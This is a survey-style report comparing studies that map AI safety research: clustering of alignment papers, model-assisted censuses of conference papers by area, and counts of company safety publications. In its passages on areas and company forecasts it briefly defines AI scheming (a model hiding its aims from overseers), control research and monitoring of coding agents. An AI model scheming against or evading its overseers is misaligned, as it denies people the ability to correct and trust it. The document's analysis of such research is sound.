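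They then ran each item's title and abstract, or the first few paragraphs of a forum post without an abstract, through SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. SPECTER turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, and texts on related subjects get similar lists. Its developers used citations to train it, so citation patterns partly influence this method too, even though the model's only input is the text of each item.

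Kirchner and colleagues used k-means clustering to form groups from these numbers. The software places a chosen number of centres among the items, assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Adding centres always brings items closer to one, so researchers usually stop when another centre would no longer reduce the distances much. Kirchner and colleagues used this rule to choose five groups, as they describe in their forum post *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, but they acknowledge that the choice is partly subjective.

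| Cluster | Subject | Items | Share | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 | 31% | Armstrong (154) |
| Value alignment | Understanding human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them | 670 | 21% | Armstrong (54) |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 19% | Steinhardt (20) |
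| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 | 18% | Levine (55) |
| AI governance | Political, economic, military and ethical sides of the transition to advanced AI | 383 | 12% | Kokotajlo (21) |

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the posts and preprints combined. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the shares are approximate.

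Kirchner and colleagues named each cluster based on its most prolific authors, then checked the name against the cluster's most common words. They call the labels "putative". Neither robustness nor interpretability has its own cluster, although these were the two largest areas in Toner and Acharya's count. Governance has its own cluster here, whereas Toner and Acharya searched only for technical work. The two studies are most similar on agent alignment. Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell are among the five most prolific authors in that cluster, and they also co-wrote two of the three most-cited papers in Toner and Acharya's reward-learning clusters.

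The foundations cluster is large mainly because of the forum, where theoretical work tended to appear, while applied work tended to appear on arXiv. The study had three forum posts for every preprint and counted each post as much as a full paper, so a few people who posted often could make an area look big. The five most prolific authors in alignment foundations had 444 authorships in total, equal to 45% of the number of items in the cluster, though they wrote slightly fewer items than that if they wrote some together. The top five in tool alignment had 75 authorships, equal to 13%.

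The researchers suspected that they had missed recent papers, because their preprints fell off sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing. To find them, they trained a classifier to distinguish the alignment preprints from other preprints that those papers cited. Given one of each, it would score the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. They ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept every paper that scored above a threshold, which added 4,621 papers to the original 707. They report that the overall structure of their map stayed the same, but they give no new cluster sizes. Preprints would outnumber forum posts by more than two to one in the enlarged collection, so foundations might no longer be the largest cluster.

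It's also unclear how many of the 4,621 papers are about alignment. The classifier reliably rejected papers on quantum physics, but that is an easy test. Telling alignment papers from other AI research is much harder, and a classifier that scores 75% could make many mistakes when most of the papers are about something else.

In a later study, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic indexes in November 2023 for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They screened 2,783 results, including some found through the references of influential papers, and kept 383. They left out forum posts. Based on which terms occur together in titles and abstracts, they found four groups: human and social concerns such as trust and accountability, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning (mostly classification), and adversarial attacks and defences.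 The most common type of risk in these papers was noise and outliers in data. These groups are very different from the earlier study's, partly because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh grouped terms instead of papers. The source also matters, since a search for "robust" in academic indexes will naturally find more about noisy data than a crawl of the Alignment Forum.

### Clusters or a fixed list?

Clustering's main advantage is that it can find groups nobody thought to look for. Toner and Acharya found a cluster of nearly 1,500 papers on extracting decision rules from neural networks, a topic few lists of safety areas would include. Clusters can also show that people who share a label belong to different research communities, as happened with reward learning and robotics.

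Clustering can only find groups that already contain papers. A study with a fixed list of areas can include one that someone considers important and report that it has three papers, or none, which is often the most useful result for a funder looking for gaps. Clustering also separates papers by whatever most distinguishes their citations or vocabulary, which may be the type of robot or the website where the papers appear.

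Clusters are also a weak basis for measuring trends, because they change whenever someone runs the software on new data, while a fixed category can keep the same definition from year to year. CSET's map had a major update in August 2021, before Toner and Acharya's report came out, so their eight clusters no longer existed in their original form when it was published. They listed the closest matches in the new map instead. In December 2025 CSET changed the method, and the map now groups papers by both citations and similarity of text. According to *Big changes to the Map of Science*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), some of the old clusters had mixed very different subjects because one article happened to cite another, which may be how negotiation and English classes ended up together. The new clusters don't correspond one-to-one to the old ones. Different runs of the algorithm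 on the same data also often put the same document in different clusters, according to ETO's documentation, and CSET filters out unstable links to reduce this.

More recent work uses clustering as a first step and relies on people to define the categories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, ran topic-modelling software on 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers to get an overview. They then wrote their own categories over three rounds of revision, ending with 56 kinds of risk and 70 kinds of remedy for safety alone. One of them assigned each paper up to three categories. This brings back the judgement that clustering was supposed to avoid, but it allows rare topics to appear and a paper to belong to more than one topic.

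Both 2022 studies also describe a field that has since changed a lot. Toner and Acharya's report, which placed training with human feedback under robots, came out a month before OpenAI's paper on using that technique to train language models to follow instructions. Kirchner and colleagues gave language models as the typical example of a tool, as opposed to an agent that acts in an environment. Many safety papers now study language models that act as agents, and these papers would fit both clusters in that study.

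## Which safety areas fill the main machine learning conferences?

Interpretability is the largest area, with 28% to 35% of safety papers. Research on attacking models and defending them against attacks makes up about a quarter, and alignment training accounts for 18% to 20%. These figures come from two censuses published in 2026. In each, a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted by a set of conferences, picked out the safety papers and gave each one a main area from a fixed list.

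Machine learning researchers usually publish their most important work at conferences. The AI Safety Research Tracker (2026), a website with a public dataset, covers three of the leading ones, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026. Its creators counted 2,328 safety papers among 55,794 accepted papers (4.2%). Silva and Oduro, who wanted to know whether safety research deals with racial harm, counted 2,182 safety papers among 69,290 (3.1%) at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. The ten are the same three plus AAAI (AI in general); ACL, EMNLP and NAACL (language processing); and FAccT, AIES and EAAMO (ethics and society).

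### How the models sorted the papers

The Tracker's creators used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to sort each paper into one of four classes: AI safety (described as "frontier & misalignment"); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model then assigned every safety paper to one of 17 areas and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety is to the paper. Anyone can look up a paper on the site and read the model's explanation for its label.

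Silva and Oduro used almost the same four classes but worked in two stages. In the first, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave each paper a single class according to its main focus. They instructed the model to keep a paper if it was unclear whether it belonged in safety or ethics, because the second stage could remove papers but not restore them. The first stage produced 3,172 safety candidates, 4.6% of the corpus.

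In the second stage, a later version of the model reread the candidates with a much longer prompt, about 4,100 words, that included worked examples of borderline cases. It scored each paper 1 if safety was a side note, 2 if it was one of several equal goals and 3 if it was the main goal. Dropping the papers that scored 1 removed 990 candidates, nearly a third. Screening first made the process about 81% cheaper than using the long prompt on every paper. However, the second stage could not change a paper's class. The model could flag a safety candidate as belonging under reliability, but the paper stayed in the safety count unless it also scored 1.

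The rules for borderline cases are stricter for some areas than for others, and they favour interpretability. Research that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason counts as safety, even if the model is a toy. Explanations of narrow models count as reliability, and explanations meant for the people a system affects count as ethics. Attacks that extract training data from a language model count as safety, but training methods that protect privacy count as ethics. A small experiment on how a toy network does arithmetic can therefore count as safety, while even a major paper on fooling image classifiers counts as reliability.

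### Growth since 2019

The two censuses give similar shares for every year they both cover. Silva and Oduro don't give separate totals for 2021 and 2022, but subtracting the other years leaves 126 papers for those two years combined. The Tracker lists 31 papers (0.7%) for 2021 and 48 (1.0%) for 2022.

| Year | Tracker: accepted papers | Tracker: safety papers | Tracker: share | Silva and Oduro: safety papers | Silva and Oduro: share |
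|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 9,672 | 79 | 0.8% | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The Tracker's 2026 figures cover only ICLR and ICML. NeurIPS is scheduled for 6 to 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026). Adding it will probably change the safety share little, because the share is similar at all three conferences, but it will raise the number of safety papers. If NeurIPS accepted as many papers as in 2025 and 8.3% of them were about safety, it would add about 440. Silva and Oduro left out 2026 because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings.

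How fast safety research has grown depends on how strict the count is. The share of papers that passed both of Silva and Oduro's stages rose thirteenfold between 2020 and 2025, from 0.5% to 6.4%. The share that passed the first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year, so it rose only fourfold, from roughly 2% to roughly 8%. Silva and Oduro take the steady gap as a sign that the trend is real, and its direction surely is. But the steady gap also means that only about a quarter of the candidates from 2020 passed the second stage, compared with about four fifths of those from 2025. Papers with safety as a real goal have multiplied much faster than papers that merely touch on it, provided the model identified such goals equally well in both years.

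Some of the growth also reflects a change in what machine learning researchers study. A definition of safety that centres on highly capable systems mostly covers work on large language models. Someone who attacked image classifiers in 2021 and chatbots in 2024 may have been doing very similar work, but only the later papers count as safety research under Silva and Oduro's rules.

Safety research may have grown only a little faster than language-model research as a whole. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at ACL, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the computer vision conference CVPR. They found fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword up to 2022, and 3,720 in 2025. The share of all papers at those conferences with such a keyword rose about fivefold, from under 4% to 19%. Safety's share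 in the Tracker grew about sixfold over the same three years. The comparison is rough because the two sources cover different conferences.

Clustering papers by topic, which does not require defining safety in advance, gives some support for the trend. In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grouped 104,482 papers from 22 conferences into more than 300 topics and found the steepest growth in safety and robustness. However, they combine the two, and their 2025 data lack thousands of papers from the big machine learning conferences.

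Safety papers also grew to outnumber ethics papers. Silva and Oduro counted 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers in 2025, although the number of ethics papers was still growing and their share of accepted papers had stayed between 5% and 7% since 2020. Over six years, safety papers made up 3.7% of everything accepted at the three ethics conferences, slightly more than their 3.1% share at the other seven conferences. That was only 63 papers, and Silva and Oduro conclude that safety research barely enters the ethics conferences, but those conferences are very small.

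### The areas compared

Silva and Oduro's list includes all 17 of the Tracker's areas and two more. Among these areas, safeguards are protections built around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring means watching a model in use for signs of trouble. A model is scheming when it hides its real aims from the people in charge of it, and control research looks for ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it is scheming. Model organisms are models that researchers give a harmful trait so they can study that trait. Agent foundations is the theory of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. Biorisk is the danger that AI will help someone cause a biological catastrophe, and AI welfare concerns whether AI systems themselves can be harmed.

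| Area | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28.2% (657) | 34.9% (761) |
| Alignment training | 19.6% (457) | 18.2% (398) |
| Adversarial robustness | 12.8% (298) | 5.8% (127) |
| Red-teaming | 12.3% (286) | 19.3% (422) |
| Safeguards | 8.5% (199) | 5.7% (124) |
| Scalable oversight | 7.0% (164) | 5.2% (113) |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | not on the list | 4.2% (91) |
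| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2.4% (55) | 0.5% (11) |
| Monitoring | 2.3% (53) | 0.8% (18) |
| Multi-agent safety | 1.9% (45) | 0.9% (19) |
| Scheming and deception | 1.5% (34) | 0.6% (14) |
| Agent foundations | 1.2% (27) | 1.7% (37) |
| Policy and governance | 1.1% (26) | 1.0% (21) |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | not on the list | 0.6% (13) |
| Control | 0.4% (9) | 0.1% (2) |
| Strategy and forecasting | 0.3% (8) | 0.3% (6) |
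| Model organisms | 0.2% (5) | 0.1% (3) |
| Biorisk | 0.1% (3) | under 0.1% (1) |
| AI welfare | 0.1% (2) | under 0.1% (1) |

Most of the papers in these totals are very recent, although the headings give long periods. Three quarters of the Tracker's safety papers are from 2025 and 2026, and 59% of Silva and Oduro's are from 2025.

The biggest disagreement in the table is over adversarial robustness and red-teaming, but together the two areas make up nearly the same share of safety papers in both studies, 25.1% in the Tracker and 25.2% in Silva and Oduro's census. A paper that presents a new way to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules can reasonably go under either heading. The model probably classified more of these papers as robustness for the Tracker and more as red-teaming for Silva and Oduro. Neither study's figure for one of these areas alone helps much in judging whether the field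 does enough red-teaming.

Most of the gap in interpretability probably comes from the different periods covered. Silva and Oduro's yearly figures combine interpretability with monitoring, and the combined share fell to 32.5% of safety papers in 2025. The two areas total 30.5% in the Tracker, where recent years count for more.

The small areas differ more in relative terms. Silva and Oduro emphasise that control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together account for just 28 papers, or 1.3%, although fears of catastrophe are central to the public case for safety research. In the Tracker, the same four areas have 101 papers, or 4.3%. The Tracker's share may be higher partly because it includes 2026, and its creators report that work on scheming and dangerous-capability evaluations has grown from almost nothing. The lists of areas also differ. Silva and Oduro have two further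 areas for evaluations, with 104 papers between them, and without those areas some of these papers might have been counted under dangerous capabilities.

Both studies count a paper only under its main area, which affects the counts for small areas most. If a team looks inside a model for signs that it is lying, the paper could be counted under interpretability and not under scheming.

### Which area was largest in the early years?

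The censuses disagree about the years before 2023. According to the Tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and monitoring already made up 55.9% of safety papers in 2020, and their share then fell for five years. Depending on the study, a reader could conclude that interpretability has been rising or declining.

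The two studies started from much the same papers. For 2020, both list 3,669 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Silva and Oduro also included 3,277 papers from other conferences, which may explain part of the difference. Many researchers at ACL and EMNLP were then studying what language models such as BERT had learned about grammar and meaning, and this work fits the rule for interpretability well.

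How Silva and Oduro classify work on image models is probably more important. In 2020 most research on adversarial attacks concerned image classifiers, and they count that work as reliability. Robustness, red-teaming, alignment training, safeguards and all the evaluation areas together made up only 18% of the papers they counted as safety that year, or six papers, so at most six were on adversarial robustness.

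The Tracker seems to include more of this work, but not nearly all of it. It counts 105 safety papers across all areas for 2020–2022. Toner and Acharya's largest cluster, almost entirely about adversarial examples, already had over 4,400 papers in their 2022 report, and the leading machine learning conferences were a natural place to publish such work. If the Tracker had counted it all as safety, its early totals would almost certainly be much higher. In Khanbayov and Kurban's keyword data, "robustness" was also about two and a half times as common as "interpretability" between 2017 and 2025, whereas in both censuses interpretability is more than twice the size of adversarial robustness. Both censuses must therefore have classed most robustness research as outside safety.

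With so few papers, a slightly looser rule for what counts as safety research would be enough to change the order. Interpretability and monitoring's 55.9% share for 2020 is 19 papers out of 34, so each paper accounts for about three percentage points. If Silva and Oduro had accepted 20 more papers, on attacks against image classifiers, from the nearly 7,000 in their corpus for that year, that share would have dropped to 35% and adversarial robustness would have been larger. They mark every year with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. The Tracker has only 26 for 2020, so its early ranking is no more reliable.

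The field's most dramatic apparent change also involves small numbers. Agent foundations went from six papers at these conferences in 2020 to about eight in 2025, but its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because other areas grew enormously. Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared", based on that fall in share. Interpretability and monitoring likewise lost almost half their share while growing from 19 papers to about 417.

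The broader shift that Silva and Oduro describe is better supported, because the later years have hundreds of papers. Robustness, red-teaming, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations together reached 60% of safety papers in 2025. Silva and Oduro link this to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers widely used systems to attack and constrain. The starting share of 18% deserves less weight, because a different rule for image models would have raised it considerably.

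### What the papers use as evidence

Silva and Oduro's labels for methods and evidence, which can overlap, show how differently safety and ethics researchers work.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's inner workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Designing attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies involving people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
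| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Auditing a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About 24 of the 2,182 safety papers involve a human study, and about nine involve an audit. Nearly all the rest test models on benchmarks or with other automatic scores, which are easy to repeat but provide little evidence of how people behave when they use a system.

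The 99% of papers outside the 1% figure may still involve people. The published comparison leaves out the codebook's separate label for human evaluation, in which people rate a model's output. The labeling model also processed only abstracts, so it would miss a small user study described only in the body of a paper. The contrast with ethics also partly reflects differences between conferences. About a third of the ethics papers come from the three ethics conferences, where interviews and audits are more common, compared with 3% of the safety papers. Comparing safety and ethics papers from the same conferences would be fairer.

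Even so, the lack of human studies is surprising in scalable oversight, which is about helping people supervise AI. The labels for human studies and participant data each appear on about 24 safety papers. Even if no paper had both labels and all of these papers were about scalable oversight, more than half of that area's 113 papers would have neither. Much of this research apparently involves no human supervisors, at least none mentioned in the abstract. Researchers can use a weaker model in place of the person, but that leaves open whether the results apply to people.

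The share of papers that mention harm to people or social groups also varies by area. It is only 2% in interpretability, compared with 17% in alignment training and 22% in red-teaming. The highest share is 46%, in auditing and third-party evaluation, but that is six papers out of 13. Generic references to harmful content or catastrophe don't count as harm to people here, so a low share does not by itself show that an area's papers are unrelated to safety. But Silva and Oduro also found that 37% of safety papers describe no harm of any kind. Many of these are probably interpretability papers, which can qualify as safety papers by explaining how models reason without saying what might go wrong. If so, part of interpretability's lead comes from work that its authors might call the science of neural networks rather than safety research.

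### How independent are the two censuses?

The agreement between the censuses is less reassuring because they share much of their data and method. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 59% of Silva and Oduro's corpus. The two studies' counts of accepted papers from these conferences are identical for 2020, 2022 and 2023, and differ by one for 2024. Both studies also used models from the same family and gave them only titles and abstracts.

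The categories are also nearly the same. The four classes have almost identical names, and Silva and Oduro's 19 areas are the Tracker's 17 plus two kinds of evaluation. Silva and Oduro don't mention the Tracker. They write that they adapted their areas from published research agendas, one by Anthropic and one by a large international group of researchers, so the two lists may have a common origin.

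Similar models are likely to make the same mistakes when they sort many of the same abstracts into the same categories. If DeepSeek's models too readily count any paper about the inside of a neural network as safety research, both studies will overstate interpretability. Silva and Oduro had a model from another family repeat part of the work, but it used the same prompts, so this check can't reveal problems with the categories themselves. Disagreements between the studies are therefore often more informative than agreements. For the same three conferences and years, either robustness or interpretability can look like the field's early focus, depending on a rule about image models.

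Khanbayov and Kurban's keyword counts are a more independent check on recent growth, because they don't use DeepSeek or any definition of safety. They show interpretability growing faster than the conferences, though they can't show what share of safety research it makes up. Papers with the keyword "interpretability" reached 4.4 times their 2022 level by 2025, while the total number of papers grew 2.3 times. "Mechanistic interpretability", the attempt to work out the exact algorithms inside a network, went from 13 papers in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025.

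## What safety research do the leading AI companies publish?

Between January 2022 and July 2024, most safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were about learning from human feedback or interpretability. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers, 50 of them in these two areas. Anthropic has since published the most research on extreme risks, although company rankings change a lot depending on how joint papers are credited.

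Delaney and colleagues work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and wrote mainly for people who fund safety research. A funder who doesn't know what the companies are doing might pay for research that duplicates theirs. Funders may also want to back approaches the companies aren't trying, so that safety doesn't depend only on the approaches the companies chose.

### Eighty papers from three companies

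Delaney and colleagues included a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They went through the three websites by hand and searched arXiv for titles containing certain safety terms. The research also had to be technical and relevant to building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. This ruled out work on fixing systems already in use, on technical tools for governance and on making society more resilient to AI. They assigned each paper to the category that fitted it best.

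| Approach | What it involves | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Using people's preferences in training, including on tasks that people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translating a model's inner workings into concepts people can understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Improving a system's worst performance on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
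| Safety evaluations | Testing whether a system has dangerous capabilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measuring and reducing any tendency to gather power or resources | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Getting systems to report their knowledge and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Finding new ways to build AI that are inherently safer, for example with formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
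| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Giving simple models a harmful trait in order to study it | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reducing risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The human feedback category combines what other studies call alignment training and scalable oversight, so it includes both the standard method for making chatbots helpful and speculative ideas such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. The count of 31 papers therefore doesn't measure how much work the companies were doing on supervising systems more capable than people. Delaney and colleagues expected the companies to concentrate on the techniques that were ready to use.

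The split by company appears only in a chart, apart from a remark in the text that Anthropic produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers. Elsewhere in the study, the total number of interpretability papers is 19. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version, which included only 61 papers because of a coding error. Either way, Google DeepMind and OpenAI can't have produced more than seven interpretability papers between them.

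That is almost certainly too few. Arthur Conmy, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, commented on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, that the study had missed about half of the team's output. He listed three papers and two blog posts, plus two more papers that would count if the definition were as broad as the one for human feedback. Adding all seven would at least double the other two companies' total. Delaney replied that most of the papers were not on the company's website and did not have the right words in their titles. The blog posts were a harder case, because the study did include informal updates by Anthropic's interpretability team, which Anthropic's website lists as papers. Delaney and colleagues let each company decide what counted as a paper, and Anthropic's standard was looser.

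### What the companies stand to gain

Companies don't publish all their safety research, so Delaney and colleagues also considered how much a company would gain from each approach. They looked at three incentives: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation and more useful products. They left out the values of leaders and employees, because it was unclear how these would affect the choice of research.

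Training with human feedback makes chatbots much more helpful and less likely to offend users or give illegal advice. The benefits of interpretability research are less direct. It impresses technical recruits more than customers, though it may help a company design better models. A company that understands its models could more easily obey a law requiring explanations, but progress in interpretability might also make such a law more likely.

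Companies want to show regulators and customers that their models are safe, which gives them a reason to design evaluations that are easy to pass. Outside research on evaluations is therefore valuable, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that governments and philanthropists might support such work regardless of how much the companies do.

For the seven approaches with three papers or fewer, they made tentative forecasts.

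| Approach | Reasons for companies to pursue it | Reasons not to | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking tendencies | The danger grows as models become more capable | Limiting power-seeking could make agents less useful | More research |
| Honest AI | Reliable answers open up new markets | Some of the methods are still very theoretical | More research, perhaps unpublished |
| Unlearning | It helps with privacy law and prevents embarrassing leaks | It doesn't make models more useful | More research |
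| Control | It might let companies use models that could be misaligned | It suggests that a company's own models may have bad intentions | More research if outsiders show that it works |
| Model organisms | It is a way to test safety techniques, and Anthropic pioneered it | It could alarm the public and encourage regulation | Incentives stay weak |
| Multi-agent safety | Companies increasingly build agents that will have to deal with other agents | When several systems interact badly, it is hard to say which developer is to blame | Incentives stay weak |
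| Safety by design | Governments might one day require it | It takes a long time and would mean moving away from deep learning, the basis of current AI | Incentives stay weak |

Model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design were the approaches with few or no papers and no expected rise in incentives. Delaney and colleagues concluded that research on them might progress slowly without help from governments, philanthropists, civil society or academia.

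Their argument about model organisms is partly legal. If a company's own research shows that its products might be dangerous, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent when something goes wrong. One commenter on the forum post replied that the effect on regulation depends on what the company expects to find. If researchers struggled to produce a deceptive model, that would suggest alignment is easier than feared and weaken the case for new rules.

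The same commenter asked why control wasn't on the list, since it had no papers and apparently little to offer the companies. Delaney and colleagues left it off because they had found nothing about control that conflicted with company incentives. That distinction seems weak, because by their own account multi-agent safety, which is on the list, has a clear commercial use, arguably a stronger one than control has. The choice of these three approaches therefore depended more on judgement than the method suggests.

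The zero for multi-agent safety also omits relevant work by Google DeepMind, which had a team on game theory and interactions between agents and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for traits such as cooperation. The count excluded this work for reasons such as a first author from outside the company or a title without the right keywords.

### The forecasts two years later

By 2026, model organisms had become a regular subject for the companies' safety researchers. The evidence comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Anthropic's fellowship programme offers mentoring on model organisms, as do Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers who volunteer at MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers. The legal and reputational worries evidently haven't stopped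 the companies from working on the subject. But the mentoring doesn't show how many papers they have written about it, and the Index doesn't divide its own count of papers by area.

Control research has grown too, as Delaney and colleagues thought it might. It is on the same lists of mentoring subjects, and a Google DeepMind report from April 2025 proposed basing release decisions partly on evidence that the company would catch a model misbehaving. OpenAI has described a system that monitors the coding agents it uses internally. A separate model reads each agent's full record, including its reasoning, and alerts the company to suspicious actions. Delaney and colleagues discussed a similar idea from control research, in which a weaker but trusted model checks the code that a stronger one writes.

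There is less sign of change in multi-agent safety, which isn't among the listed mentoring subjects. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which covers company papers up to March 2025, describes research on the safety of agents as notably absent despite a boom in products that use them. A Google DeepMind fund for outside researchers names "robust safety guarantees" as a priority, which overlaps with safety by design. The largest commitment that Delaney and colleagues mention is the British government's £59 million for a programme on AI with formal guarantees, which fits their view that outsiders would have to pay for this research.

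The Index also contains a recent count of company research, covering work that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks from misuse or misalignment.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
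| All nine companies | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 | 127 |

The other four companies, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, have no entries. Anthropic's output nearly doubled in 2025, but the total for all nine companies hardly changed. The number of safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences doubled that year, according to the AI Safety Research Tracker. This suggests that universities and other organisations account for most of the field's recent growth, though the two counts use very different standards. ETO, which defines safety broadly, found 125 safety articles from Alibaba between 2019 and 2024, while the Index lists one for the whole period after 2022.

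The Index's trend is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the people choosing the papers changed partway through. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website tracking AI companies' safety practices, compiled the entries up to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute added the rest. The dataset began as *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, which drew on Delaney and colleagues' papers but had a narrower standard of relevance. In that post, Stein-Perlman called the rules for inclusion "somewhat inconsistent" and said he mostly ignored collaborations with outside researchers, an omission that matters a great deal for companies that mentor many of them.

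Stein-Perlman wanted safety researchers to score every paper, to compare the companies on quality as well as quantity, but dropped the idea because scorers would be hard to find. According to the post, a smaller company also deserves more credit than a large one for the same output. The Index's totals are not adjusted for quality or company size.

### Companies compared with universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and three co-authors, compares company research with academic work. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. These came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). They used a keyword search to find papers on safety and reliability,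 then had a language model reject false matches, which left 1,178 papers.

The model assigned each of these papers to one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment, including deception and power-seeking
- risks and behaviour of models after deployment
- ethics and bias
- safety of agents and groups of agents
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

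The companies' research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Their interest in bias declined, while bias remained far more prominent in academic research. The companies gave low priority to policy and the effects of deployed products throughout the period.

Strauss and colleagues split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. The rows labelled "all generative AI" in their data tables seem to leave out the safety papers, so dividing the safety row by that row gives 20% for the companies instead of 16%.

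The companies publish less than the universities, but other researchers cite the companies' work far more. The figures below cover all generative AI research, with credit split in the same way.

| | Citations per paper | Papers | Total citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
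| Five companies | 78 | 1,527 | 119,845 |
| Six universities | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

Google DeepMind's total includes the rest of Google. For safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities, but only Google DeepMind has more safety papers than every one of them.

Even after accounting for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimated that a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%. Company papers often describe the methods behind famous products, and people cite them partly for that reason, so the higher odds don't necessarily mean that the research is better.

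Citation totals also depend heavily on a few papers. The dataset lacks OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three quarters. Strauss and colleagues also think they underestimated the companies' impact, because they didn't collect papers from Meta's website. They collected papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, which was essential for Anthropic because they found none of its papers in OpenAlex. ETO relies partly on OpenAlex, so Anthropic's absence from ETO's list of the top ten companies may be partly due to a gap in the data.

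Strauss and colleagues' main complaint is that companies "severely neglect" the risks of products in use. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight subjects, such as medicine and misinformation, and found them in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table shows the number of papers on each subject and, in brackets, their share of all generative AI papers from that group.

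| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Behaviour, such as flattery, persuasion and addictiveness | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
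| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

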